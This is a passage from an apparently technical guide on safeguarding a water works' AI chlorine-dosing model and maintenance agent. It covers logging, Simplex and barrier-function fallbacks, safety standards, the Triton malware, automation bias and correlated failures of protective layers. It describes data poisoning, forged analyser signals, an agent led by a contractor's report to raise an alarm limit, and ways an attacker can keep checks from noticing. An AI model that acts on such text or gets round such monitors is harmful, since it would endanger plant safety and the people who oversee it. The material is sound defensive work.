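The divisor comes from the normal distribution, in which two independent values differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average. Suppose a model predicts each week how many hours of downtime a generator will need. The average prediction is 12 hours, and successive predictions differ by 2.3 hours on average. The standard deviation is then about 2.0 hours, and the limits are about 6 and 18 hours. A prediction of 25 hours would therefore raise an alarm. Eight predictions in a row on the same side of the centre line would suggest a smaller but lasting shift, which a cumulative-sum test can also detect.

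The alarm may mean that the generator is failing, which is what the model is meant to predict, so staff should inspect the generator before they dismiss the prediction. Successive predictions may also share much of their data, in which case the formula makes the limits too narrow.

Charting the difference between the model's chlorine dose and that of a simple formula is more useful than charting the dose itself, which would react to every change in the river. When the flow is steady, the chlorine demand is roughly the dose of half an hour ago minus the present residual. If that dose was 2.0 and the residual is now 0.7, the demand is 1.3, and a dose of 2.1 should restore the residual to 0.8. If the model proposed 2.6, the difference would need an explanation. This chart could expose a bad update, but false readings would skew both doses equally.

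### Checking accuracy later

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the most direct test of a model, but it can take a long time. The generator model in CISA's example predicts failures 30 days ahead. If staff replace the part after a warning, they may never learn whether it would have failed. They can still examine the old part for wear and record what they find.

The chlorine model's predictions can be checked after half an hour, but against readings from the same analyser that supplies one of its inputs. If that analyser is frozen at 0.8, the model will appear perfectly accurate. Staff therefore need to compare some of the results with a water sample tested by hand.

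*Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) suggests retraining when a measure such as the prediction error stays above its limit for a set number of consecutive periods. In a plant, this should trigger an investigation instead, because automatic retraining would give an attacker a way to poison the model. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) found that detectors that did well with clean training data were not necessarily robust to contaminated data.

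### A season, a new pump, a dirty probe or an attack

Suppose the operator holds the dose at 2.0 and the outlet reading falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Warmer water may have raised the chlorine demand from 1.2 to 1.4, or a newly fitted pump may be delivering 10 per cent less chlorine than the PLC commands. Deposits may be making the probe read 0.2 too low, or an intruder may be subtracting 0.2 from the signal to make the model add too much chlorine. A drift test on the historian's readings would give the same result in all four cases.

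The plant can tell them apart by using evidence that does not pass through the analyser. For example, it can weigh its chlorine store to measure how much the pump actually uses, which is a simple form of mass balance.

| Cause | Hand test at the outlet | Chlorine used per hour | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | 0.60 | 2.0 kg | A laboratory test shows a demand of 1.4 |
| New pump | 0.60 | 1.8 kg | The maintenance log records the replacement |
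| Dirty probe | 0.80 | 2.0 kg | Cleaning the probe corrects the reading |
| Altered signal | 0.80 | 2.0 kg | The analyser's own display shows 0.80 |

The hand test matters most at first, because it shows whether the water has changed or only the reading. A residual of 0.60 is well above the level at which the safety system acts, so the operator can safely hold the dose for the few minutes the test takes. If the model kept control, it would add more chlorine in response to the false reading.

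A second analyser could make the same comparison continuously. It should have its own probe and cable, since a blockage in a shared sampling pipe could make both analysers wrong. An intruder who tampered with the first analyser itself could also falsify its display. The second analyser's reading would still differ, but staff would have to inspect the first analyser to tell tampering from a fault.

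A maintenance record is weaker evidence because it suggests an explanation but doesn't prove it. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that an attacker can inject false data during a genuine change. An intruder who knew about the new pump could alter the signal the same week, and staff might blame the pump.

Some systems try to identify the cause automatically. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) describes one for soft sensors, models that estimate quantities a plant can't measure continuously. The system uses shift logs, maintenance records and a few process signals to choose among causes such as measurement bias or a change in load. This could help when new samples and retraining take hours or days. But none of the causes it considers is an attack, so it would probably classify the altered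 chlorine signal as measurement bias.

*BALLAST* (2026) does consider attacks. It protects an emulated version of SWaT by repeatedly changing network addresses, and a learned model of the plant blocks any change that might disturb the process. A separate mass balance checks the learned model against the flow of water in and out of a tank. If the model and the sensors agree but the balance doesn't add up, the system flags the readings as manipulated. If the model and the sensors disagree but the balance adds up, the model is probably wrong. The system treats the error as an attack if the gap opened within an hour, and as a maintenance problem if it grew over weeks.

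With a tenth of the training data poisoned, the model approved unsafe changes in 78.5 per cent of attacks without the checks and 12.1 per cent with them. The paper reports 100 trials of each attack, which could not produce such fractions if each trial either succeeded or failed, so the figures are best treated as approximate. The one-hour rule also relies on the speed of a change, which is a poor guide to its cause. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) notes that ordinary drift can be sudden, as it would be after a pump replacement. An attacker can also defeat the check by changing both the readings and the command records so that the balance still adds up, as *BALLAST* acknowledges.

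### What to record

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the model received and what it did. CISA calls for logs of timestamps, inputs and outputs, and for an AI identity that is distinct from ordinary machine and user accounts. For each chlorine dose, the water works could record

- the time and the model's identity
- the hashes of the model and its configuration file
- the three readings exactly as the model received them, with the time of each
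- the dose it proposed and the dose the PLC accepted
- the gateway's decision and any operator override.

At 200 bytes each, a year of dose records would take up about 105 megabytes, so the plant has no reason to keep only a sample. The records should go to a separate server where the model's account cannot change or delete them.

Investigators can then load the recorded version of the model and run it on the recorded readings. If it produces the same dose, the model worked as built, and the investigators should check the readings or the training data. If the dose differs, the model, its settings or the software around it has probably changed. Comparing the recorded readings with the historian's copy can show whether they changed on the way to the model.

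An agent needs a fuller record, because its actions depend on what it has read. For each tool call, the log should record the task, who requested it, the exact parameters, the result and any approval. The plant should also keep a copy of every document the agent read, since the sender could later edit or delete the original. Investigators asking why the alarm limit on pump 3 rose to 11 can then trace the number to the contractor's report.

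The gateway and the tools, not the agent, should write this log. Investigators need it because an LLM's answers vary, so they can't rely on repeating the request. The log will contain sensitive plant information, so it needs its own access controls.

### Incidents without an intruder on the server

When a computer behaves strangely, security staff usually look for signs of an intruder, such as unfamiliar programs, unexpected logins or altered files. Tampering with the analyser's cable leaves none of these signs on the model's server. The model file has the right hash, the account has made its usual requests, and the network traffic is normal, so staff might conclude that no attack took place.

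Staff often wipe a compromised server and restore it from a clean backup, but this could fail here too, because the restored model would receive the same false readings and propose the same wrong doses. Wiping the server might also destroy evidence.

CISA advises operators to include attacks on AI systems and failures of them in their incident response plans. At the water works, the plan could start by switching dosing to its fallback and testing the water by hand. Staff would then save the logs and the model's files before restarting anything, and trace each input back to its instrument. The response has to include someone who understands the process, because a security analyst may not know that a perfectly steady chlorine reading is suspicious. Engineers should keep data from the affected period out of any training set until the investigation ends.

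### When "normal" keeps changing

Ordinary monitoring of computers and networks works well for a model's server. CISA recommends collecting access logs and records of network connections for AI systems, and tracking what data leaves them. Conventional detectors have trouble when legitimate behaviour changes, as *METANOIA* (2025) describes for computers whose users switch to a new working environment. This should be less of a problem for a server that runs only one model.

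The model's answers are harder to judge because both the plant and the model change. A new pump changes which readings are normal, and retraining changes which doses are normal for the same readings. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) says that most drift detectors assume changes in the data are unrelated to the deployed model, whereas an attacker chooses changes for their effect on it.

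The water works can make this easier by keeping a separate baseline for each version of the model and renewing it only after an independent measurement. It should also avoid installing a new model and a new pump in the same week, because if the doses then shifted, staff would have no stable reference for either change.

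## Safety limits and fallbacks that the model cannot override

Tracing a wrong dose to its cause takes time, and meanwhile the chlorine model issues another dose every minute. The plant needs automatic limits that apply whatever the model outputs, on equipment that the model's account has no permission to change. The maintenance agent in the earlier example could raise the alarm limit on pump 3 because it had write access to that limit.

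### A slow slide through fixed limits

Simple limits are the usual starting point. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation. The survey's author, Michael Hoffman, recommends checking an AI system's setpoints against equipment limits, as control systems already check what operators type. He also recommends capping how fast values can change, flagging anything outside the normal range and having a person approve safety-related changes.

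Plants first need to know which AI systems can write setpoints. Among operational AI deployments in the survey, 26 per cent could send data or commands back to control systems, and for another 26 per cent the respondents weren't sure. The AI platform, the cloud host and the automation vendor each supply a part of the system, and none of them documents what the whole system can do.

Suppose the water works keeps the PLC's range of 1.0 to 3.5 milligrams per litre and adds a maximum change of 0.1 a minute. A sudden jump to 6 fails both tests, but a slow decrease passes them, as it does the gateway's conditions. The chlorine dose can fall from 2.0 to 1.0 in ten minutes, which leaves no residual if the chlorine demand is 1.2.

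After six minutes, the dose would drop to 1.4, which gives a residual of 0.2. The safety system would close the outlet valve when that water reached the outlet half an hour later. By then, the contact tank would hold 500 cubic metres of badly disinfected water, and some weakly disinfected water would already have left.

A better limit depends on the state of the water. The World Health Organization's guideline is a residual of at least 0.5 milligrams per litre after at least 30 minutes of contact, at a pH below 8. Engineers multiply the two numbers to compare different conditions, which here gives 15. If T is the contact time in minutes, the lowest acceptable dose is

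minimum dose = demand + 15 / T

| Flow (m³/hour) | Demand (mg/L) | Contact time (minutes) | Residual needed (mg/L) | Minimum dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 30 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 30 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 1,500 | 1.2 | 20 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 1,500 | 1.7 | 20 | 0.75 | 2.45 |

A fixed minimum of 2.45 would cover every row, but in the first row it would leave a residual of 1.25, well above the plant's target. The figure of 15 is a simplification, because cold water and resistant parasites need more. Some of the water in a real tank also reaches the outlet early, so engineers use a shorter contact time than they would calculate from the tank's volume alone.

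The rule also needs a current value for the demand, but the plant's estimate is half an hour old because it comes from the outlet analyser. If the demand can rise by 0.3 in half an hour, a cautious engineer would add 0.3 to the minimum. In the first row, that raises the minimum to 2.0, the plant's normal dose, so the model could no longer lower the dose. An instrument at the inlet that measures organic matter would give earlier warning and allow a smaller margin. It would also help against the frozen analyser, which would give this rule the same wrong reading that it gives the model.

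### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

If a rule only rejects bad doses, the PLC holds the last accepted dose, which may become unsafe as the river changes, so a fallback has to take over. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It runs a complicated controller that nobody can fully verify alongside a simple one that engineers can. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, whose main flight controller was new and whose secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747.

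At the water works, a Simplex arrangement would repeat these steps every minute.

1. The chlorine model proposes a dose.
2. A monitor calculates what residual that dose will produce.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the water safe after one more minute at that dose, a switch passes the proposal to the pump.
4. If it couldn't, or if the proposal or a sensor reading is missing, the switch gives control to the backup.
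5. The backup stays in control until the plant has been stable for a set time and an operator has looked into the cause.

The third step is the most important because the monitor must switch to the fallback before the plant becomes unsafe, while recovery is still possible. Automatic train protection similarly applies the brakes while there is still enough track to stop before the signal.

The plant has no second dosing point, so under-dosed water cannot be corrected once it enters the contact tank. The monitor must therefore check each dose before the pump delivers it. As the dose falls from 2.0, the monitor would accept 1.7 in the third minute and reject 1.6 in the fourth. A monitor that measured only the outlet would not detect the problem until the thirty-fourth minute, when the tank would already be full of under-dosed water.

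The backup can be a simple calculation, such as adding 0.8 to the demand from the latest laboratory test and multiplying the sum by the flow. An engineer can check the result for every flow and demand the plant expects. The calculation doesn't use the outlet analyser, so a frozen analyser can't affect it. It will waste chlorine whenever the demand falls between tests, but it only has to be safe until someone takes over.

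The backup controller, however, is verified only under certain assumptions. If a storm raises the demand from 1.2 to 1.8 just after a test, the backup leaves a residual of only 0.2. The plant therefore has to state the conditions in which the backup is valid and what happens outside them, which may be a shutdown. Simplex offers little for some processes because no simple controller can hold them steady.

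If an oversensitive monitor switches to the backup several times a day for no good reason, the plant gets little benefit from the model, and staff will be tempted to disable the monitor. Engineers can run the monitor in shadow mode first to count the unnecessary switches. They should also make the backup follow the current dose while it waits, so that the dose doesn't jump at handover.

### Barrier functions: slowing down near the edge

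A control barrier function changes the model's command only as much as safety requires, whereas Simplex replaces it completely. Aaron Ames and colleagues developed the modern form of control barrier functions in the 2010s. An early example was adaptive cruise control, in which a car must keep a safe distance whatever speed the driver has chosen.

Engineers first define a number h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. The controller then has to satisfy

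dh/dt ≥ −a·h

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and a is a positive constant. Each minute, the margin may lose only a limited fraction of what is left, so its maximum rate of shrinking falls as it gets smaller. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not shrink any further. If the margin starts at h(0), after time t it is at least h(0)·e^(−at), which never reaches zero.

For the water works, h can be the residual that the present dose will produce, minus the required 0.5. With a dose of 2.0 and a demand of 1.2, the residual is 0.8 and the margin h is 0.3. If a is 0.1 per minute and the PLC applies the condition once a minute, the margin must stay above 90 per cent of its previous value.

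| Minute | Lowest dose under the fixed limits | Lowest dose under the barrier condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.71 |

Each time the model proposes a dose, a small program finds the nearest dose that satisfies the condition. In the first minute, it leaves a proposal of 1.98 unchanged and replaces a proposal of 1.90 with 1.97.

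The condition can also require the program to raise the dose. If demand rises from 1.2 to 1.3 in a minute and the dose stays the same, the margin falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so the program has to raise the dose to at least 2.07. A rise of 0.4 in a minute would require a dose of 2.37. The fixed cap of 0.1 a minute would delay that increase by several minutes, so the plant should cap decreases more tightly than increases.

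The guarantee depends on a correct description of the process, an accurate reading of its state, and a pump that can deliver the required dose. These are easy to specify for a dosing line, though the state reading remains vulnerable. For a process with dozens of interacting variables, finding a suitable h is difficult. Some researchers train a neural network to supply one, but engineers then have to verify that network too.

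### Two learning controllers in service

Companies have run learned controllers on real equipment for years, with safeguards of this general kind. In 2016, Google's AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres, but operators found that applying the recommendations took too much effort. In 2018, DeepMind announced a version that controlled the cooling directly.

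Every five minutes, the data centre's AI system took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict energy use under different settings, and chose the best settings that met a list of safety constraints. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own constraints. Operators could switch off AI control at any time, returning the plant to its ordinary rules. Operators also restricted the AI system to a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for reliability.

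DeepMind reported energy savings of about 12 per cent at launch and about 30 per cent after nine months. In a 2022 paper, Jerry Luo and colleagues reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent from trials of a similar approach at two other sites with the cooling company Trane. Jim Gao, who led the original work at Google, left to co-found Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres and industrial plants.

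The second case is more like the water works. In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa let a reinforcement-learning controller, which learns by trial and error, run part of a chemical plant for 35 days at a site then owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The controller adjusted valves on a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling. Experienced operators had set these valves by hand because conventional control had not worked.

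The controller learned by trial and error in a simulator. Plant staff reviewed it before it operated any valves, and it then worked through the plant's existing control system, whose interlocks stayed in place. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the plant had adopted the controller permanently after about a year of use, and that it had cut steam consumption by 40 per cent compared with manual control. In 2025 the company announced several such controllers at a Saudi Aramco gas plant.

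All these figures come from companies that built or used the systems. They cover energy and product quality, but not how often the safeguards had to intervene, which matters most here. A safeguard that never intervened may have been unnecessary or never properly tested. Both processes also change slowly and can fall back on conventional operation. The cases support using learned controllers under those conditions but provide little evidence about faster or more dangerous processes.

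### What functional-safety standards allow

A Simplex monitor is only as trustworthy as the process used to build it. Functional safety is the discipline of showing that safety equipment will work when needed. Its basic international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function that rarely has to act, level 1 means failing less than once in ten demands, and level 4 means failing less than once in 10,000.

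The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against one use of AI in safety systems, though people sometimes cite the standard as a ban on all of them. A table of software techniques lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction", meaning AI that corrects faults while the system runs, as not recommended at safety integrity levels 2, 3 and 4. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice to an assessor. The standard gives no method for assessing a learned model, and in practice this is a larger obstacle than the table.

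Its approach assumes that developers can trace each requirement through the design to a test, which they cannot do for a model with no complete specification. Relying on testing alone takes many trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a function fails less than once in n demands, engineers need about 3n trials without a failure. Level 2 requires n of at least 100, or about 300 trials, and level 4 requires about 30,000 trials. The trials must also resemble the demands the plant will face, which nobody can ensure when an attacker chooses the inputs.

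The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses the gap and sorts uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. The examples below apply its categories to the waterworks.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within the safety function | A model decides when to close the outlet valve |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model checks the safety analyser for wear |
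| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | A tool drafts the safety program or its tests |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it | The chlorine model |
| D | Lies outside and cannot affect it | A separate model forecasts the office's electricity bill |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover Class I. Class II needs additional methods that developers can identify, and no sufficient methods are known for Class III. A small, fixed decision tree might fall into Class I, but a large neural network probably would not.

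The chlorine model is at level C and isn't a safety device, but each bad dose may require the safety system to act. If that system has to act ten times as often, it has ten times as many chances to fail. Simplex and barrier functions help by reducing how often it has to act. If the plant relies on them for safety, though, they become safety functions themselves and need the same scrutiny as the safety system.

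A technical report provides information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

Few operators seem to have mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation. In a survey reported in Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally done so. Nozomi and another security vendor sponsored the survey.

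CISA and its partners advise that plants should almost certainly not use language models for safety decisions, because the models tend to produce plausible but false information. This advice is easy to apply to a model that would control a valve, but harder to apply to one that answers operators' questions. If an operator asks an assistant whether it is safe to bypass the chlorine analyser for an hour, the plant should refer the question to a written procedure or an engineer.

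The agencies also want operators' existing safety procedures to cover failures of the AI system and ways to bypass or replace it. Many plants already use a suitable method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply words such as "no", "more", "less" and "late" to each part of a process. For the chlorine model, engineers would identify the slow slide by applying "less" and a dose based on old readings by applying "late".

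### When attackers went for the safety system

All these arrangements assume that the last layer, the safety system, is intact. In 2017 attackers reached that layer at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They gained control of an engineering workstation for the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. Their malware, later named Triton, communicated with the controllers in the vendor's own protocol and tried to install new code in them.

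The attackers exposed themselves by accident in August, when some of the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the process down, as designed. Investigators then found the malware. In an analysis published that December, the security company FireEye concluded that the attackers were probably preparing to cause physical damage. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute.

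Someone who controls a safety system can trip the plant for no reason, or disable the trip and leave the plant running without protection. Disabling the trip causes no harm until something else goes wrong. At the water works, an intruder who had poisoned the chlorine model or frozen its analyser would already have caused that other fault, and would need only to raise the safety system's upper limit or remove its lower one to cause harm.

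Triton involved no AI, and the relevant defences are conventional. The Triconex controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program and that a remote intruder couldn't turn, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A key switch should also protect the monitor and barrier limits at the water works, with an alarm whenever the key leaves its normal position. Their program shouldn't share a workstation or accounts with the chlorine model's server.

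Safety engineers have traditionally studied equipment faults and human error rather than sabotage. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that 23 per cent included OT cyber risks in HAZOPs or similar safety assessments as part of their recovery planning.

### People as the last fallback

When no automatic protection is left, official guidance relies on people. CISA asks for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to traditional automation or manual control. Whether that works depends first on how much time operators have. At the water works, an alarm on the dose would sound in the fourth minute of the slide, thirty minutes before the first inadequately treated water reached the outlet. An operator would have time to check the reading, take a sample and correct the dose, though someone would still have to deal with the water already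 in the tank. An alarm on the outlet residual would leave no time, because the water would already be leaving. Other processes allow much less than thirty minutes. In the SWaT experiments described earlier, a well-informed attacker could push the pH to a level that damages membranes within minutes.

People also check less when a machine is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with the help of an automated aid. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without one. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though reliable instruments contradicted it. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey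 found the same bias in experts and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it.

The other difficulty is that operators can lose the skill they need to take over. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that is partly about process plants, describes how automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn and leaves them the rare, abnormal cases that need the most skill. Operators at the water works who haven't chosen a dose for two years would have to choose one during a storm, with a suspect analyser. CISA recommends maintaining manual skills and training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses.

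"Manual" covers several situations of very different difficulty.

| What has failed | What sets the chlorine dose | What staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The simple backup | Test the demand regularly |
| The model and the backup | An operator, through the HMI | Enter a new dose when the flow or the demand changes |
| The whole supervisory system | An operator at the pump | Read gauges, adjust equipment by hand and coordinate by radio |

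The most widely quoted figures concern the last row and come from the yearly survey of industrial security that SANS (2026) presented on 10 November. SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central SCADA or DCS control. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 15 per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said partially, and 40 per cent didn't know. The remaining 11 per cent or so presumably said no.

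A week later, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The report, based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, argues that US policy on AI security should make operational resilience a central aim. It also cites the 15 per cent figure, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

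The figure is a self-assessment, and it doesn't measure how many plants could manage without AI. A plant that loses only its dosing model still has its PLCs and screens, and is far better off than one that has lost its SCADA system. The 40 per cent who didn't know may be the more useful result, since an operator can't plan around a fallback nobody has tried. In 2023 SANS found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. That was a different question, because a plant can have such a plan without being able to run that way for two days.

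Managers are much more confident than the people who would do the work. Every security leader in the 2026 survey expected operations to continue even if office IT were completely compromised, and 62 per cent expected to run temporarily on manual controls. SANS cautions that the sample of leaders was smaller. The leaders' exercises may help explain the difference. Help Net Security reports that 83 per cent of leaders required office IT security staff to take part, while only 58 per cent required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators. Manual operation may also depend on very few people, as 68 per cent of practitioners said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response to an incident or create severe operational risk.

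SANS recommends testing these plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). The water works could do more at little cost by having an operator set the dose for one shift a month while the model runs in shadow mode. Engineers could measure how long staff, including those on the night shift, take to notice a bad reading and correct the dose, then set the monitor's alarms to leave at least that much time.

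## Whether the layers fail independently

The water works now has an anomaly detector, a minimum-dose rule, a safety system and an operator to guard against the chlorine model's errors. Any of these can fail, and their combined protection depends on whether they fail at the same time. Process engineers have a standard way to calculate that protection, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, and AI layers often don't.

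### Multiplying the layers

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often a particular accident will happen. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, a branch of the engineering society AIChE, developed it in the 1990s with Dow and other companies. The core of the method is one multiplication:

frequency of harm = f × P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ

Here f is the number of times a year that something starts the accident, and each P is the probability that one protective layer fails when the plant needs it.

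British fuel depots adopted the method after a petrol tank at Buncefield, north of London, overflowed in December 2005 and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, so the alarms that depended on it didn't sound, and a separate high-level switch didn't work either. In *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, Chambers (2020) works through a similar accident with illustrative figures. Two of the five possible causes he considers are below.

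| Factor | The gauge sticks | Staff open the valves to the wrong tank |
|---|---|---|
| Times a year | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Share of the year when the tank is filling | 0.137 | Not needed |
| Chance of calm weather and ignition | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Gauge alarm and operator fail | 1 | 0.1 |
| Separate level check fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Separate automatic trip fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explosions a year | 0.0000033 | 0.0000060 |

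The alarm gets no credit in the first column because it reads the gauge that has stuck. Entering 0.1 there would make this cause look ten times rarer than it is. Chambers also adds up all five causes, and the total is almost four times that of the worst single cause.

### What counts as a layer

Engineers can count a safeguard in the calculation only if it would prevent the accident when it works, it shares no component with the cause or with another counted layer, and they can check its performance. The consultancy Primatech lists seven attributes that the Center proposed for such layers, including access security and management of change. A detector hosted in a vendor's cloud may lack both, since the vendor can replace it without the plant's approval.

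Ordinary control systems get limited credit for reducing risk, even when they are independent. Kenexis, another consultancy, explains in a podcast that the process-safety standard caps each such layer at a tenfold reduction in risk and counts at most two control-system items in one scenario. A learned detector running in the control system can therefore be credited with at most a tenfold reduction, however well it performs on benchmarks.

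Analysts do not always follow these rules. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven studies from fuel-storage sites in detail. Some treated dependencies between causes and layers inconsistently. Others split a human error into several steps and multiplied their probabilities as if the steps were independent, which could make the error seem rarer than it is.

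The same mistake is easy to make at the water works. Suppose the outlet analyser freezes during a steep rise in chlorine demand once every ten years. The plant claims three layers: a detector that fails one time in ten, an operator who fails one time in ten, and a safety system that fails one time in a hundred. The detector and the operator both rely on the frozen reading, and only the safety system has its own sensor. The correct figure is therefore 0.1 × 0.01, or one accident in 1,000 years. Treating all three layers as independent would give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one accident in 100,000 years.

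Even a correct LOPA estimates risk only to an order of magnitude, as the Process Improvement Institute's *Lesson from Applying LOPA throughout the Process LifeCycle* points out. Its probabilities also describe accidents rather than attacks. A layer that fails one time in ten against random faults may fail every time against an intruder who has found its weakness. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) says failure probabilities are harder to estimate for AI safeguards than for reactor equipment, partly because AI systems vary more in design and fail in more ways.

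### Common causes and the beta factor

Components can fail together without sharing a part. A technician might calibrate two chlorine analysers with the same contaminated solution, or deposits might foul both probes in the same week. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and usually describe it with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that have a common cause. If a component fails at rate λ, then

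λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures that affect one component alone, and the second covers those that also affect its twin. If each of two components fails with a small probability p, the probability that both fail is roughly

P(both) ≈ [(1 − β)p]² + βp

For two analysers that each fail one time in a hundred, even a small β matters.

| β | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
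| 6% | 1 in 1,450 |
| 15% | 1 in 640 |

In this simple model, adding more identical analysers hardly reduces the chance of losing all of them. With a β of 15 per cent, that chance stays near βp, or 1 in 670, however many the plant installs.

Field data support the higher values. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested a β of 15 per cent for level, pressure, temperature and flow sensors, compared with 6 per cent in the industry's 2013 handbook. Across all the equipment types studied, it suggested values of 11 to 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in the handbook. Results varied widely between sites, and some sites had no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so a plant should adjust the average to its own conditions.

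β is effectively 1 for wrong answers from copies of the same trained model. If the water works ran the chlorine model on two servers with the same readings, both would propose the same wrong dose. The second copy protects only against a server crash.

### What gets past the first layer

A working detector can still miss an attack, so operators also need to know whether their layers miss the same attacks. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so 1 attack in 1,000 gets through. But if an attack that gets past one layer has a 0.7 probability of getting past the next, 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049, so 49 in 1,000 get through.

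| Chance of passing each later layer | Attacks per 1,000 that pass all three |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 100 |

Each layer may still stop nine attacks in ten when engineers test it alone, so they can't tell the first row from the last using those results. To find the right row, they have to test the second layer on the attacks that the first one missed.

Independence matters more as the number of layers grows. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take ten layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended and tentatively concluded, from theory rather than tests, that many of them fail under the same conditions. They argue that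 researchers should often prefer a technique that fails under different conditions from the rest, even if it is less reliable.

In a hypothetical plant, the first detector misses 100 attacks in 1,000. A second, similar detector misses only 80, but 70 of those are among the 100 that the first one missed, so 70 attacks pass both. If the plant instead adds a crude physical check that misses 300 attacks in 1,000, spread evenly across all the attacks, only 30 of the first detector's 100 misses also pass the check.

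### Why AI layers miss the same things

The chlorine model and an autoencoder that monitors the process would probably learn from the same two years of historian records. If the river had no algal bloom in those years, the first bloom will fall outside the training data of both. They also read the same sensors, so a forged turbidity value reaches both at once.

Layers that use language models can also fail together because many products from different vendors run on the same few underlying models. The water works might buy a maintenance agent from one company and a tool that checks its actions from another, both built on the same model. Different models also make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. If so, replacing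 the agent's and the checker's models with more capable ones could reduce total errors but raise the share that the checker misses.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers, working separately, each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program. Several versions often failed on the same input. If they had failed independently, a majority vote among them would almost always have been right.

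In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of people. They used the original specification, five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests, and the team ran each of these on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The failures came from a few recurring bugs, and the team traced most of them to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

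If an operator uses two different brands of agent to write a control program and its safety interlock, the programs are less independent than the operator might expect. For example, if the requirements document is unclear about when a pump may restart, both agents may misread it in the same way.

### Attacks that work on several models

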